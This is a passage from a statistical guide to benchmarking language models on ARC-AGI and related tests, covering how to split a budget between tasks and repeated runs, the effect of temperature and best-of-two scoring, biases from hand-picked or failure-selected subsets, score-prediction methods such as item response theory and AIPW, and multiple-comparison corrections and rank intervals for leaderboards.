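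Suppose the budget covers *B* calls to one model. With *K* runs per task, the researcher can test *n* = *B*/*K* tasks. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

*variance of the score = (Kτ² + σ²) / B*

The variance rises with *K*, so one run per task is best as long as untried tasks remain. The table shows the standard error of a score from 120 calls, calculated with Miller's values and with those from the ArcMemo runs without memory (*τ²* = 0.162, *σ²* = 0.087).

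| Use of 120 calls | Miller's values | ArcMemo's values |
|---|---|---|
| 120 tasks, 1 run | 4.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 60 tasks, 2 runs | 5.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 30 tasks, 4 runs | 6.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 12 tasks, 10 runs | 9.1 points | 11.9 points |

The same rule holds for predicting a score on a fixed benchmark. Run-to-run variation then depends only on the total number of calls, so spreading them over more tasks reduces the task-sampling error without increasing that variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares such plans on another kind of test. Making every call three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding items first and then varying the prompts.

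Repeats become worthwhile when the researcher runs out of tasks or when new tasks are expensive to make. For the second case, Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task. With *c_t* for the cost of making a task and *c_r* for the cost of one run, it is

*K = √(σ²c_t / (τ²c_r))*

In their data, repeated runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost about 3.5 times as much as a run. The public ARC tasks are free, so this applies only to people who write new puzzles.

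A few repeats are also useful for estimating *σ²*, which cannot be estimated from a single run. The simplest method is to run the same tasks twice and halve the fraction whose result changes. If 6 of 30 tasks change, for example, the estimate is 0.10. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs for this purpose and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

### When one model is much cheaper

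A general model often costs so little that running it again barely affects the budget. Suppose one run of the reasoning model A costs *c* times as much as one run of the general model B. If A runs each task once and B runs it *k* times, each task costs *c* + *k*, measured in runs of B. A fixed budget then covers a number of tasks proportional to 1/(*c* + *k*), so the variance of the difference is proportional to

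*(c + k) × (ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²/k)*

Raising *k* shrinks the last term but leaves money for fewer tasks. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives the best compromise:

*k = √(c × σ_B² / (ω² + σ_A²))*

With *c* = 26, close to the price ratio in the earlier GPT-6.2 Astra example, and Miller's values for the variances, the best *k* is about four. A budget for 30 tasks with one run of each model would also cover 27 tasks with one run of A and four of B, which lowers the minimum detectable difference from 34 points to 30. The choice of *k* doesn't need to be exact, since any value from two to eight gives a variance within about 6% of the minimum.

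The formula gives fewer repeats when the general model solves almost nothing. At a score of 5%, *σ_B²* cannot exceed 0.0475, so *k* is at most about two. Once both models have run every available task, *ω²* no longer affects the choice, and the best ratio of B's runs to A's is √(*cσ_B²*/*σ_A²*), or about five if the two run-to-run variances are equal.

With several runs of B per task, the exact sign test no longer applies directly because B's average score on a task can be a fraction. The researcher can instead subtract B's average from A's result on each task and calculate the standard error from the spread of these differences.

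### Why a lower temperature does not help

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run is identical. Miller shows that lowering the temperature to remove run-to-run variation can turn that variation into task-sampling error.

His example uses true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1. This removes run-to-run variation but triples *τ²* from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Total variation was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from task sampling at 0.2 and from run-to-run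 variation at 0.8.

A lower temperature can also change the score being measured. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several coding agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified. One agent's average score fell from 31.4% at a temperature of 1 to 20.4% at zero, while another showed no significant change.

Setting the temperature to zero does not make runs identical in practice either. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points in some settings, which they attribute to how servers round numbers and group requests. Tiny differences early in an answer can lead an agent to a different solution. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, reports that 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at a temperature of zero. Some reasoning models do not let users choose a temperature, as Zhou and colleagues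 found with o4-mini.

### How best-of-two scoring changes the variance

Under the two-attempt rule of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model that solves a task with probability *u* on one attempt gets credit for it with probability 1 − (1 − *u*)² if the attempts are independent. A 50% chance becomes 75%, and a 10% chance becomes 19%. The second attempt makes the result more predictable for tasks with *u* above 38% and less predictable for harder ones.

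In Miller's example, best-of-two scoring raises the average score from 50% to 67%. It lowers *σ²* from 0.167 to 0.133 but raises *τ²* from 0.083 to 0.089, so the standard error on 30 tasks falls only from 9.1 to 8.6 points. Averaging the two attempts would reduce it to 7.5 points, so allowing a second attempt reduces the error much less than averaging in a second run.

The two attempts do provide an estimate of run-to-run variation. The expected gain from an independent second attempt is the average of *u*(1 − *u*) across tasks, which is the single-attempt *σ²*. In the ArcMemo runs without memory, the strict score rose from 46.0% with one attempt to 54.7% with two. That gain of 0.087 matches the estimate from the count of changed tasks. ARC Prize publishes model outputs for the public tasks. If these include both attempts, anyone could estimate *σ²* for dozens of models without paying for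 new runs.

This shortcut fails when a system chooses its two answers from a larger pool. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ranked up to five candidate programs per task and submitted the two highest-ranked that gave different answers. The second answer added only 2.75 points, because when any candidate was correct, a correct one was usually ranked first.

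### ARC Prize's single run

ARC Prize scores each model on a single run. Its policy gives no reason for this, but cost is an obvious one, and each additional run would send the semi-private tasks to outside servers again.

A second run would add little to claims about ability. At a score of 50% on 120 tasks, it would reduce the standard error from 4.6 points to about 4.1, assuming the variance splits between tasks and runs as it did in the ArcMemo data. The foundation already runs the whole semi-private set, which is the most important step.

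Relying on a single run is a bigger problem for the leaderboard's ranking. If other models vary as much as Nguyen and Trinh's small model did, the difference between two single runs on ARC-AGI-2 has a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Two equally good models would then differ by more than five points about one time in twenty, even on the same tasks. The 1.3-point gap between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 in early 2026 could easily come from this variation alone.

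Single runs are much more reliable near the top of the scale, because the model solves nearly every task every time. *VISTA* (2026) reports three runs of a system built on GPT-5.6 Sol that scored 99.00, 98.90 and 99.23 on ARC-AGI-3. In the middle of the scale, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found a standard deviation of 3.99 points over ten runs of one system on 20 of the public games. The same variation per game would give a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on the 55 semi-private games. Claude Fable 5.2's lead of 10.9 points over GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness would then be too large for run-to-run variation to explain.

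Repeating only some of the evaluations is a cheap compromise. Lehmann and Vahdati evaluated 81 versions of their software once each and repeated only one version ten times to learn how far a single score could be trusted. ARC Prize could do the same with a few inexpensive models that score in the middle of the range. At Gemini 3 Flash Preview's early 2026 price, ten runs on 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks would cost about $280.

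## How the tasks in a subset are chosen

The error formulas so far are for tasks drawn at random. People also run the first files in a folder, tasks that look interesting, or tasks an earlier model failed. Such choices can shift a score by more than its standard error, and adding more tasks chosen the same way does not correct the shift.

### Random and stratified draws

In a simple random draw, every task has the same chance of selection. The researcher doesn't need to know anything about the tasks, and anyone with the random seed can repeat the draw. But a small draw can be lopsided. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. A random draw of 32 of these tasks would miss two concepts on average.

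A stratified draw prevents this by dividing the tasks into groups (strata) and drawing at random within each. With *W_h* for a group's share of the benchmark, *n_h* for the number of tasks drawn from it and *p_h* for the model's score on them,

*stratified score = Σ W_h p_h*

*standard error = √(Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h)*

Fixing each group's share of the subset keeps differences between groups from adding to the error. Suppose half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With 30 tasks drawn at random, its expected score of 60% has a standard error of 8.9 points. With 15 tasks drawn from each half, the standard error falls to 7.1 points. A simple random draw would need 48 tasks to reach the same standard error.

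The weights matter when the groups are unevenly represented. If a researcher runs 10 easy and 20 hard tasks and the model solves nine of the easy ones and six of the hard ones, the raw score is 50%, but the weighted score is 60% if each group counts for half.

Stratifying by concept gains much less. On ConceptARC-100, the open model Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the "center" items right and 33% of the "count" items, but differences between concepts make up only 9% of the total variance. The rest is variation within concepts. For a subset of 32 tasks, two per concept, with one test input from each task, stratifying lowers the standard error from 8.5 to 8.1 points, about as much as adding three tasks would.

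Stratifying by concept helps a paired comparison even less. Qwen3.5-27B's lead over GPT-OSS-120B ranges from 3 to 31 points depending on the concept, but these differences account for less than 3% of the paired variance. Stratifying takes little effort, and it mainly guards against a random draw that over-represents some concepts.

### Hand-picked and convenient subsets

Someone who picks tasks by hand can change a model's score without meaning to. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 80% on ConceptARC-100's "center", "extend to boundary" and "complete shape" tasks and 37% on its "count", "order" and "same and different" tasks. Any of these six concepts could look like a sensible choice for a short test of abstraction.

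The choice of tasks can also reverse which of two models scores higher. Across all 16 concepts, Qwen3.5-27B led Gemma-4-31B by 63.5% to 58.0%. Gemma led by 63.6% to 58.5% on four of them that a researcher interested in spatial relations might well have picked: "above and below", "inside and outside", "same and different" and the two-dimensional version of "top and bottom".

Choosing tasks for convenience can have the same effect. In a collection sorted by concept, the first 30 tasks may cover only a few concepts. The first three concepts in alphabetical order are "above and below", "center" and "clean up", on which Qwen3.5-27B averaged 72%. ARC-AGI files have arbitrary codes for names, so the first 40 may be close to a random draw, but drawing at random is just as easy. Leaving out large grids to save tokens is riskier, since those tasks are probably harder. Keeping only the tasks that finished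 before the money ran out introduces the bias seen in the unfinished o3 runs.

### The easiest items: GPT-4V in 2023

In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V on Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 all 480 ConceptARC items as text. It got 33% right, compared with 91% for people. They tested GPT-4V, which can read images, on only 48 very simple items, three for each concept, and it got about a quarter right.

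GPT-4 got about two thirds of the same 48 items right, about 40 points more than that quarter. Using GPT-4's 33% instead would make the two models look close. If the items are treated as independent, 48 are enough to establish a 40-point difference, regardless of which items both models got right.

The gap between people and GPT-4 was also smaller on the easy items. People scored 95% on them, only slightly higher than on the full set, while GPT-4's score doubled.

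A subset of simple tasks supports some conclusions better than others. The simple ConceptARC tasks gave GPT-4V an advantage, so its poor result on them is good evidence that it would have done badly on the whole benchmark. A high score would have shown little about how it would do on the harder tasks.

### Sets that every model solves or fails

Today's best reasoning models would probably solve nearly all of those 48 items, so the items would be useless for ranking them. A model wins a task only if it solves the task and the other model fails it, and the exact sign test requires at least six wins for a significant difference. On 30 tasks, two models therefore cannot differ significantly if both solve at least 25 or both solve at most five. On 120 tasks, the same holds if both solve at least 115 or both solve at most five.

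Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) ran into this limit in *Continual-ARC* when they checked whether new puzzle rules written by Claude Opus 5.5 were easier for the model that had written them. Opus solved 98.5% of the new rules and 98.5% of the public tasks used for comparison, so the researchers could not tell.

One remedy is to drop tasks on which all models get the same result. Suppose earlier models all solve 40% of a benchmark's tasks, all fail 20%, and disagree on the remaining 40%. For comparing two of those models, 30 tasks from the disputed group carry as much information as 75 random ones.

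Testing only the disputed tasks can hide a new reasoning model's largest advantage, which may be on the tasks that every earlier model failed. If the new model solves half of those, it gains ten points on the full benchmark, but none of that gain appears in its score on the disputed tasks. That score also doesn't estimate the full score, because it leaves out the easy 40% of tasks.

### Tasks that an earlier model failed

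Testing a new model only on tasks that an earlier model failed can overstate progress, because the earlier model failed some of them by chance and would solve them on a second run. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again.

The share of tasks that a model fails on one run and solves on the next is, on average, the run-to-run variance *σ²*. Dividing it by the share of tasks failed the first time gives

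*share of failures solved on a rerun = σ² / (1 − p) = f × p*

where *p* is the model's score and *f* is the run-to-run share of the total variance. The ArcMemo runs without memory are an example. On average, o4-mini failed 54 of 100 tasks in a run and solved 8.7 of those 54 in any other run. A researcher who selected the 54 failures and then tested the same model under a new name would have seen it rise from 0% to 16%.

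In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori and colleagues (2025) combined many models and methods and reported that the combination solved 26.5% of the ARC puzzles that o3 had failed with high compute. OpenAI's o3-preview had solved 366 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, leaving 34, and 26.5% of 34 is nine tasks.

If run-to-run variation made up 35% of o3-preview's variance, as in the ArcMemo runs, the model would have solved about 11 of those 34 tasks on a second run. At 20%, roughly the share for Nguyen and Trinh's small model, it would have solved about six. The reported nine falls between these estimates. The true number may be lower, because the high-compute run pooled 1,024 samples per task, which should make its answers more repeatable.

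Drori and colleagues' statement correctly describes which puzzles their combination solved, but it does not show that the combination was better than o3. Selecting o3's failures removes every task on which o3 could have won, so the nine-to-zero split is one-sided by design and its p-value of 0.004 is meaningless. To match o3's total, the combination would also have had to solve at least 357 (97.5%) of the 366 tasks that o3 solved.

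Drori and colleagues also reported solving 80% of the puzzles that 948 people had failed. There were five such puzzles, so the result is four out of five, with a Wilson interval of 38% to 96%.

Rerunning the earlier model on its failures would remove the part of the bias that comes from chance, but the selected tasks would still be ones that suit it badly. A better design treats the failures and successes as two strata and samples both. If a new system solves nine of the 34 failures and 27 of 30 tasks drawn at random from the 366 successes, its estimated score on all 400 is (9 + 0.9 × 366) / 400, or about 85%, with a standard error of about five points. That system probably scores below o3's 91.5%, even though it solved nine tasks that o3 failed.

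### How closely public and semi-private scores should agree

Researchers outside ARC Prize can run only the public tasks, which limits their choice of set. ARC Prize compares an entry's public and semi-private scores to check that its developers have not tuned it to the public tasks. Its rules have set the permitted gap at 10, 3 and 15 points in different places.

Some gap will arise by chance even without tuning. The next table shows how often an untuned entry's gap would exceed each tolerance if the two sets were independent random draws of equally difficult tasks.

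| Sets and score | Standard error of the gap | Over 3 points | Over 10 points | Over 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 400 and 100 tasks, 50% | 5.6 points | 59% | 7% | 0.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 120 and 120 tasks, 50% | 6.5 points | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 120 and 120 tasks, 90% | 3.9 points | 44% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, 25 and 55 games, 50% | up to 12.1 points | up to 80% | up to 41% | up to 21% |

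ARC Prize matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets on human accuracy, which should somewhat reduce the gap between a model's scores on them. But even two perfectly matched sets would not produce equal scores, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If they varied as much as in the ArcMemo runs, the gap would have a standard error of 3.8 points, and the gap for an honest entry would exceed three points about 43% of the time.

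A three-point limit therefore rejects many sound entries in the middle of the scale. A 15-point limit is too loose, because an entry would still pass about 78% of the time if tuning had raised its public ARC-AGI-2 score by ten points.

The assumption of equal difficulty also fails on ARC-AGI-1. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored seven points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones, which would exceed a three-point limit. But o1-preview and GPT-4o also scored lower on the semi-private tasks, which suggests that those tasks are harder rather than that one company tuned its model to the public ones.

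### Predicting a full score from earlier models' results

Earlier models' results on each task can help researchers choose which tasks to run and estimate the full score from a partial result. All the methods below start from a table of these results, with one row per model and one column per task.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, gives each model an ability *θ* and each task two numbers. *β* is higher for harder tasks, and *α* controls how sharply success depends on ability. In the version with a single ability, the probability that the model solves the task is

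*p = 1 / (1 + exp(β − αθ))*

With *α* = 2, a model of ability 1 has an 88% chance of solving a task with *β* = 0, 50% at *β* = 2 and 12% at *β* = 4. The information a task gives about ability is *α*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The task with *β* = 2 therefore gives about 2.4 times as much information as either of the others.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, predict a full score in these steps:

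1. Estimate *α* and *β* for every task from the earlier models' results.
2. Run the new model on a subset and find the ability that best explains its successes and failures.
3. Use that ability to calculate its chance of solving each task it has not run.
4. Add the tasks it solved to the sum of those chances, and divide by the number of tasks in the benchmark.

If a model solves 15 of 30 tasks and its estimated chances of solving each of the other 90 add up to 40, its predicted score is 55 out of 120, or 46%.

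Anchor points are tasks that stand in for groups of similar tasks. The researcher lists which earlier models solved each task, groups tasks with similar lists, and runs only the most typical task in each group. Each anchor is weighted by the size of its group. If three anchors stand for 60, 40 and 20 tasks and the model solves the first and third, the prediction is 80 out of 120, or 67%. If the model happened to fail the first anchor as well, the prediction would fall to 17%.

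Maia Polo and colleagues also combine the two methods, forming the groups from the item response numbers and averaging the two predictions, and call the result gp-IRT. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, their best method predicted the scores of newly released models from 100 chosen questions with an average error of under two points. A random sample of 100 would typically miss by about four points for a model that scores 50%.

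Regression estimates a model's full score directly from its results on the subset, without a theory of ability. It gives each task a weight, chosen so that the weighted results of earlier models come close to their full scores. Ridge regression, the usual form, keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise in the data. A kernel version also accounts for pairs of tasks, in case solving both is more informative than the two results taken separately.

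The gains are smaller with only a few dozen tasks and a few earlier models. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using ten earlier models, picked at random from the same pool as the test models. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 30 questions, on tests of reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and image understanding (SEED-Bench-2-Plus).

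| Method | BBH | GSM8K | SEED-Bench-2-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 6.9 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Anchor points | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| gp-IRT | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| RepCore | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues' own method, RepCore, groups questions by the earlier models' internal states as well as their right and wrong answers, so those models must be open. Its best gain over a random sample was about two points. Anchor points did worse than a random sample on all three tests, perhaps because right and wrong answers from ten models are too little information to group questions well.

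### When the new model is stronger than the earlier ones

These comparisons used earlier models of about the same strength as the ones being predicted. A new reasoning model may be stronger than all of them. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, tested that case. (Bowyer was also the first author of the earlier simulations of confidence intervals.)

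The paper's experiments used seven tests from a public leaderboard and ran 10% of each test's questions. In the hard condition, every method was fitted to 30 models from the weaker half of the leaderboard and then used to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily than a plain average. The last column is calculated from the paper's rank correlations.

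| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs of stronger models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 13% |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 16% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with ridge regression | 2.5 | 11.3 | 27% |
| mRMR with kernel ridge regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 24% |

The last method is Bowyer and colleagues' own. Its selection step, mRMR, selects questions that are informative about the full score and overlap as little as possible. The method was the most accurate for models similar to those it was fitted to, but its error was six times as large for stronger models. Fitting it to the weaker 70% of models instead of the weaker half only reduced that error to 8.6 points. The random sample was nearly as accurate for stronger models as for similar ones because it doesn't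 use data from earlier models.

The large errors look like a consistent bias. For mRMR, the average size of the error was 10.5 points, close to the root-mean-square error of 11.4, so the errors were similar in size for most of the strong models. Bowyer and colleagues also found that their method tends to underestimate the scores of the best models and overestimate those of the worst. They advise against using its subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the ones it was fitted to.

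AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method to beat the random sample. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed it in 2025 for exactly this situation. It starts from a random sample and uses the earlier models only to correct for an easy or hard draw. A ridge regression learns, from the tasks already run, how the new model's result on a task depends on the earlier models' results there. It then predicts the new model's result on every task in the benchmark:

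*AIPW score = score on the subset + share not run × (mean prediction on tasks not run − mean prediction on tasks run)*

Suppose 30 tasks are drawn at random from 120, and a model solves 18 of them. The regression predicts an average of 62% for those 30 and 54% for the other 90, so the drawn tasks are probably easier than the rest. The AIPW correction is 0.75 × (54 − 62), or −6 points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 54%. If every prediction were ten points too low, the difference between the two averages would be the same, and so would the AIPW estimate. The same bias would badly distort the estimates from the other methods.

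Its lead over the random sample was small, and the confidence intervals for the two errors overlap. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for using earlier results. It adds up the errors over all subset sizes, giving larger subsets more weight. For models stronger than the earlier ones, on six tests with right-or-wrong scoring, a version of AIPW had 6% to 29% less error than a random sample, and the paper's own method had 10% to 31% less. Regression, item response theory and anchor points all did worse than the random sample.

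Cordero Encinar and colleagues present their results as evidence that choosing tasks deliberately beats choosing them at random. But in four of the six tests on stronger models, their method fell back on random selection because the earlier models had identical results on too many questions. In those four tests, the gains came entirely from adjusting the score afterwards. In the other two, deliberate selection reduced the error by a further 5% and 9%.

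The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. For a new reasoning model, it is safe to draw the tasks at random, and better to use earlier results to adjust the model's score than to choose the tasks. Task-level results for the public ARC tasks exist for 80 systems. That is enough for such an adjustment but probably too few for item response theory, which, as Cordero Encinar and colleagues note, needs hundreds or thousands of earlier models for reliable estimates.

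With only 30 tasks, an adjustment based on 80 separate systems could easily fit noise. Zhang and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using one number per task, the share of earlier models that solved it. If that number explained 30% of the variance in the new model's results, the standard error at a score of 50% would fall from 9.1 to about 7.6 points. The adjustment would help a paired comparison less, because pairing already removes much of the effect of drawing easy or hard tasks.

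Prediction methods are especially risky for comparing a general model with a reasoning model. The general model may resemble the earlier models, in which case its predicted score will be about right while the reasoning model's will be too low. If the general model's true score were 60% and the reasoning model's were 80%, and the method underestimated only the reasoning model's score, by 11 points, the predicted gap would be 9 points instead of 20.

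None of these studies used ARC tasks (the ARC-Challenge test that some of them include is an unrelated set of science questions), and none separated the effect of a reasoning phase from that of greater strength. When Bowyer and colleagues predicted the scores of a model family missing from the earlier data but not selected for strength, mRMR's error was 1.9 points, the same as for familiar families. Unfamiliarity alone added little error, so a reasoning model of modest strength might be predictable even if a record-breaking one is not.

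### Generating new tasks

Software can now write new ARC tasks to make up for the shortage. Mondorf and colleagues built a generator that makes each task from three parts: a layout for the grid, a rule for selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For the concept "inside and outside", it might draw a hollow rectangle, select the objects inside it and recolour them. Each concept restricts which parts can go together. The finished task is a short program that can produce any number of examples.

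Mondorf and colleagues checked the tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations. An independent annotator then identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the tasks.

Scores on generated tasks are not interchangeable with scores on the originals. Eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31% on the generated tasks in ConceptARC-100, but ranked in a similar order on both. The original tasks have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. The format of some new tasks may also make them harder. In the new counting tasks, the answer appears as coloured stripes over the input grid instead of as a separate bar.

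Testing a model on several inputs that share a rule shows how reliably it applies that rule. Each ConceptARC-100 task, for example, has ten test inputs, and Qwen3.5-27B got at least one right on 93% of tasks but all ten on only 23%. The extra inputs add much less evidence about how many rules a model can find, because results on inputs that share a rule are not independent.

Lenton and colleagues used a second technique, calibrated selection, to make new tasks as difficult as existing ones. AI agents wrote 98 candidate rules, and automatic checks removed six that matched public tasks. The team then ran Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Luna at three effort levels, on the remaining 92 and on 50 public tasks. They set aside two rules that Opus often failed. From the other 90, they removed one rule at a time until 50 were left, each time choosing the rule whose removal brought the average solve rates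 closest to those on the public tasks.

GPT-6 Luna's solve rate was four to six percentage points higher on the candidates than on the public tasks. After selection, the rates differed by at most half a point. Matching rates on the models used for the selection are weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, so the team also tested two other models. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 26.5% of the new rules and 26.8% of the public tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B solved 5.5% and 8.5%, respectively.

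The match was less close within each half of the set. In one half, GLM-5.3 Flash scored 6.5 points lower than on the public tasks, and in the other it scored 6 points higher, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

Calibrated selection is also subject to regression to the mean. For a second set, based on ARC-AGI-2, Lenton and colleagues chose new rules so that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% in one half and 18% in the other, the same as on the public tasks. On fresh examples of the same rules, it solved 38% and 26%, so part of the match had come from lucky and unlucky answers. They caught this only because the generator could supply new examples.

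Calibration cost about $75 for the first set, including the two extra models, and about $660 for the second. Running a leading reasoning model on the finished tasks costs far more. At $2.04 per call, the price in the earlier GPT-6.2 Astra example, one pass over ConceptARC-100's 16,000 test inputs would cost about $32,600.

A researcher could use one input per task instead. Running the 196 tasks needed to detect a ten-point gap would then cost about $400 per model. Detecting a three-point gap would take 2,180 tasks, 580 more than ConceptARC-100 contains. The generator could produce the extra tasks, but running all 2,180 would cost about $4,450 per model.

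## Ranking more than two models

A ranking of ten models puts 45 pairs in order. On a few dozen tasks, some of the differences will look convincing by luck, and the top model's score is probably partly due to luck. A ranking therefore needs more evidence than a comparison between two models that the researcher picked in advance.

### False alarms among 45 pairs

Comparing *k* models pairwise takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 tests, and if each uses the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of models. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of 2,000 repetitions. By the normal approximation, this would happen about 63% of the time with ten equally good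 models.

The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the 45 p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be no higher than 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, the next no higher than 0.05/44, and so on. At the first p-value above its limit, the researcher stops and treats that pair and all the remaining ones as undecided.

With few tasks, the first step is hard to pass. The table shows how many tasks a model must win under the exact sign test.

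| Tasks lost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins needed for a single planned pair | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Wins needed for the first of 45 pairs | 11 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| Resulting gap on 30 tasks, 45 pairs | 37 points | 43 points | 50 points | 53 points |

Large tests have the same problem when the gaps between models are small. Mandujano Reyes also compared six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. In a second, equally defensible analysis, one of those three missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034.

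*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for significance tests, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction over all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, would each have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas had only the total scores and so used unpaired tests. Paired tests might have found more of the eight gaps significant.

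The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false claims among the differences reported, rather than the chance of making any false claim. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, applies it to nine models on about 160 tasks and finds that 34 of the 36 gaps between pairs remain significant. The two exceptions are between models ranked next to each other, with gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points. The benchmark can detect gaps of under four points on so few tasks probably because it grades answers against several criteria, and fractional scores vary less than solved-or-failed results.

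### Rank intervals for ten models on 30 tasks

A rank interval gives the places a model could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build it by counting the significant differences that remain after correction:

*best plausible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better*

*worst plausible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse*

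Suppose ten models solve 26, 24, 22 and so on down to 8 of 30 tasks. Suppose also that each model solves every task that a lower-scoring model solves, which makes the evidence as strong as these totals allow. The tasks that only one model in a pair solves then split 2 to 0 between neighbours, 4 to 0 between models two places apart, and 18 to 0 between first and last.

Without correction, a split of 6 to 0 is significant, so 28 of the 45 pairs differ. Under the Holm correction, the ten pairs with splits of 12 to 0 or more pass. The next split, 10 to 0, has a p-value of 0.0020 and would need 0.05/35, or 0.0014. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would accept 21 pairs. With Holm, the rank intervals are:

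| Tasks solved | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank interval | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 | 1–9 | 1–10 | 1–10 | 2–10 | 3–10 | 4–10 | 5–10 |

Any of six models could be the best, even though the scores range from 27% to 87%. If the same percentages came from 120 tasks, 36 pairs of models would pass the test, and no model's interval would extend more than one place above or below its position.

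These intervals hold for all ten models at once. A researcher who chose one model before the run would need to correct only for the comparisons involving that model. If it were the model with 26, its interval would shrink to 1–4. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini warn that these narrower intervals do not support choosing a model after seeing the ranking. They also found that when some models were equally good, rank intervals from an ordinary bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals built from corrected tests.

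Rank intervals also depend on what counts as an independent result. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as independent, all 15 models had distinct ranks. When they treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. Someone who ranks models on a few ConceptARC concepts and draws a conclusion about abstraction in general also has to choose whether to treat those concepts as a sample of possible concepts.

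### Why the top score tends to be too high

If ten equally good models take a test, one of them still comes first, and its score will usually be above its true ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An easy draw of tasks raises every model's score and does not decide who wins. What matters is the part of each model's error that the others do not share. With *V* for the paired variance, that part has a variance of *V*/(2*n*), so for equally good models

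*expected inflation of the top score = e × √(V / (2n))*

Here *e* is the average of the largest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. If ten models would each solve half of all such tasks and *V* is 0.25, the best of them will score about 60% on 30 tasks, which is ten points too high. On 120 tasks this inflation falls to five points. The inflation is also smaller when the models really differ, because luck then decides first place less often.

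In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the top scores on real leaderboards are inflated. They repeatedly draw a smaller sample of the tasks, find the top model in each sample and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale down the average excess to estimate the inflation on the full set.

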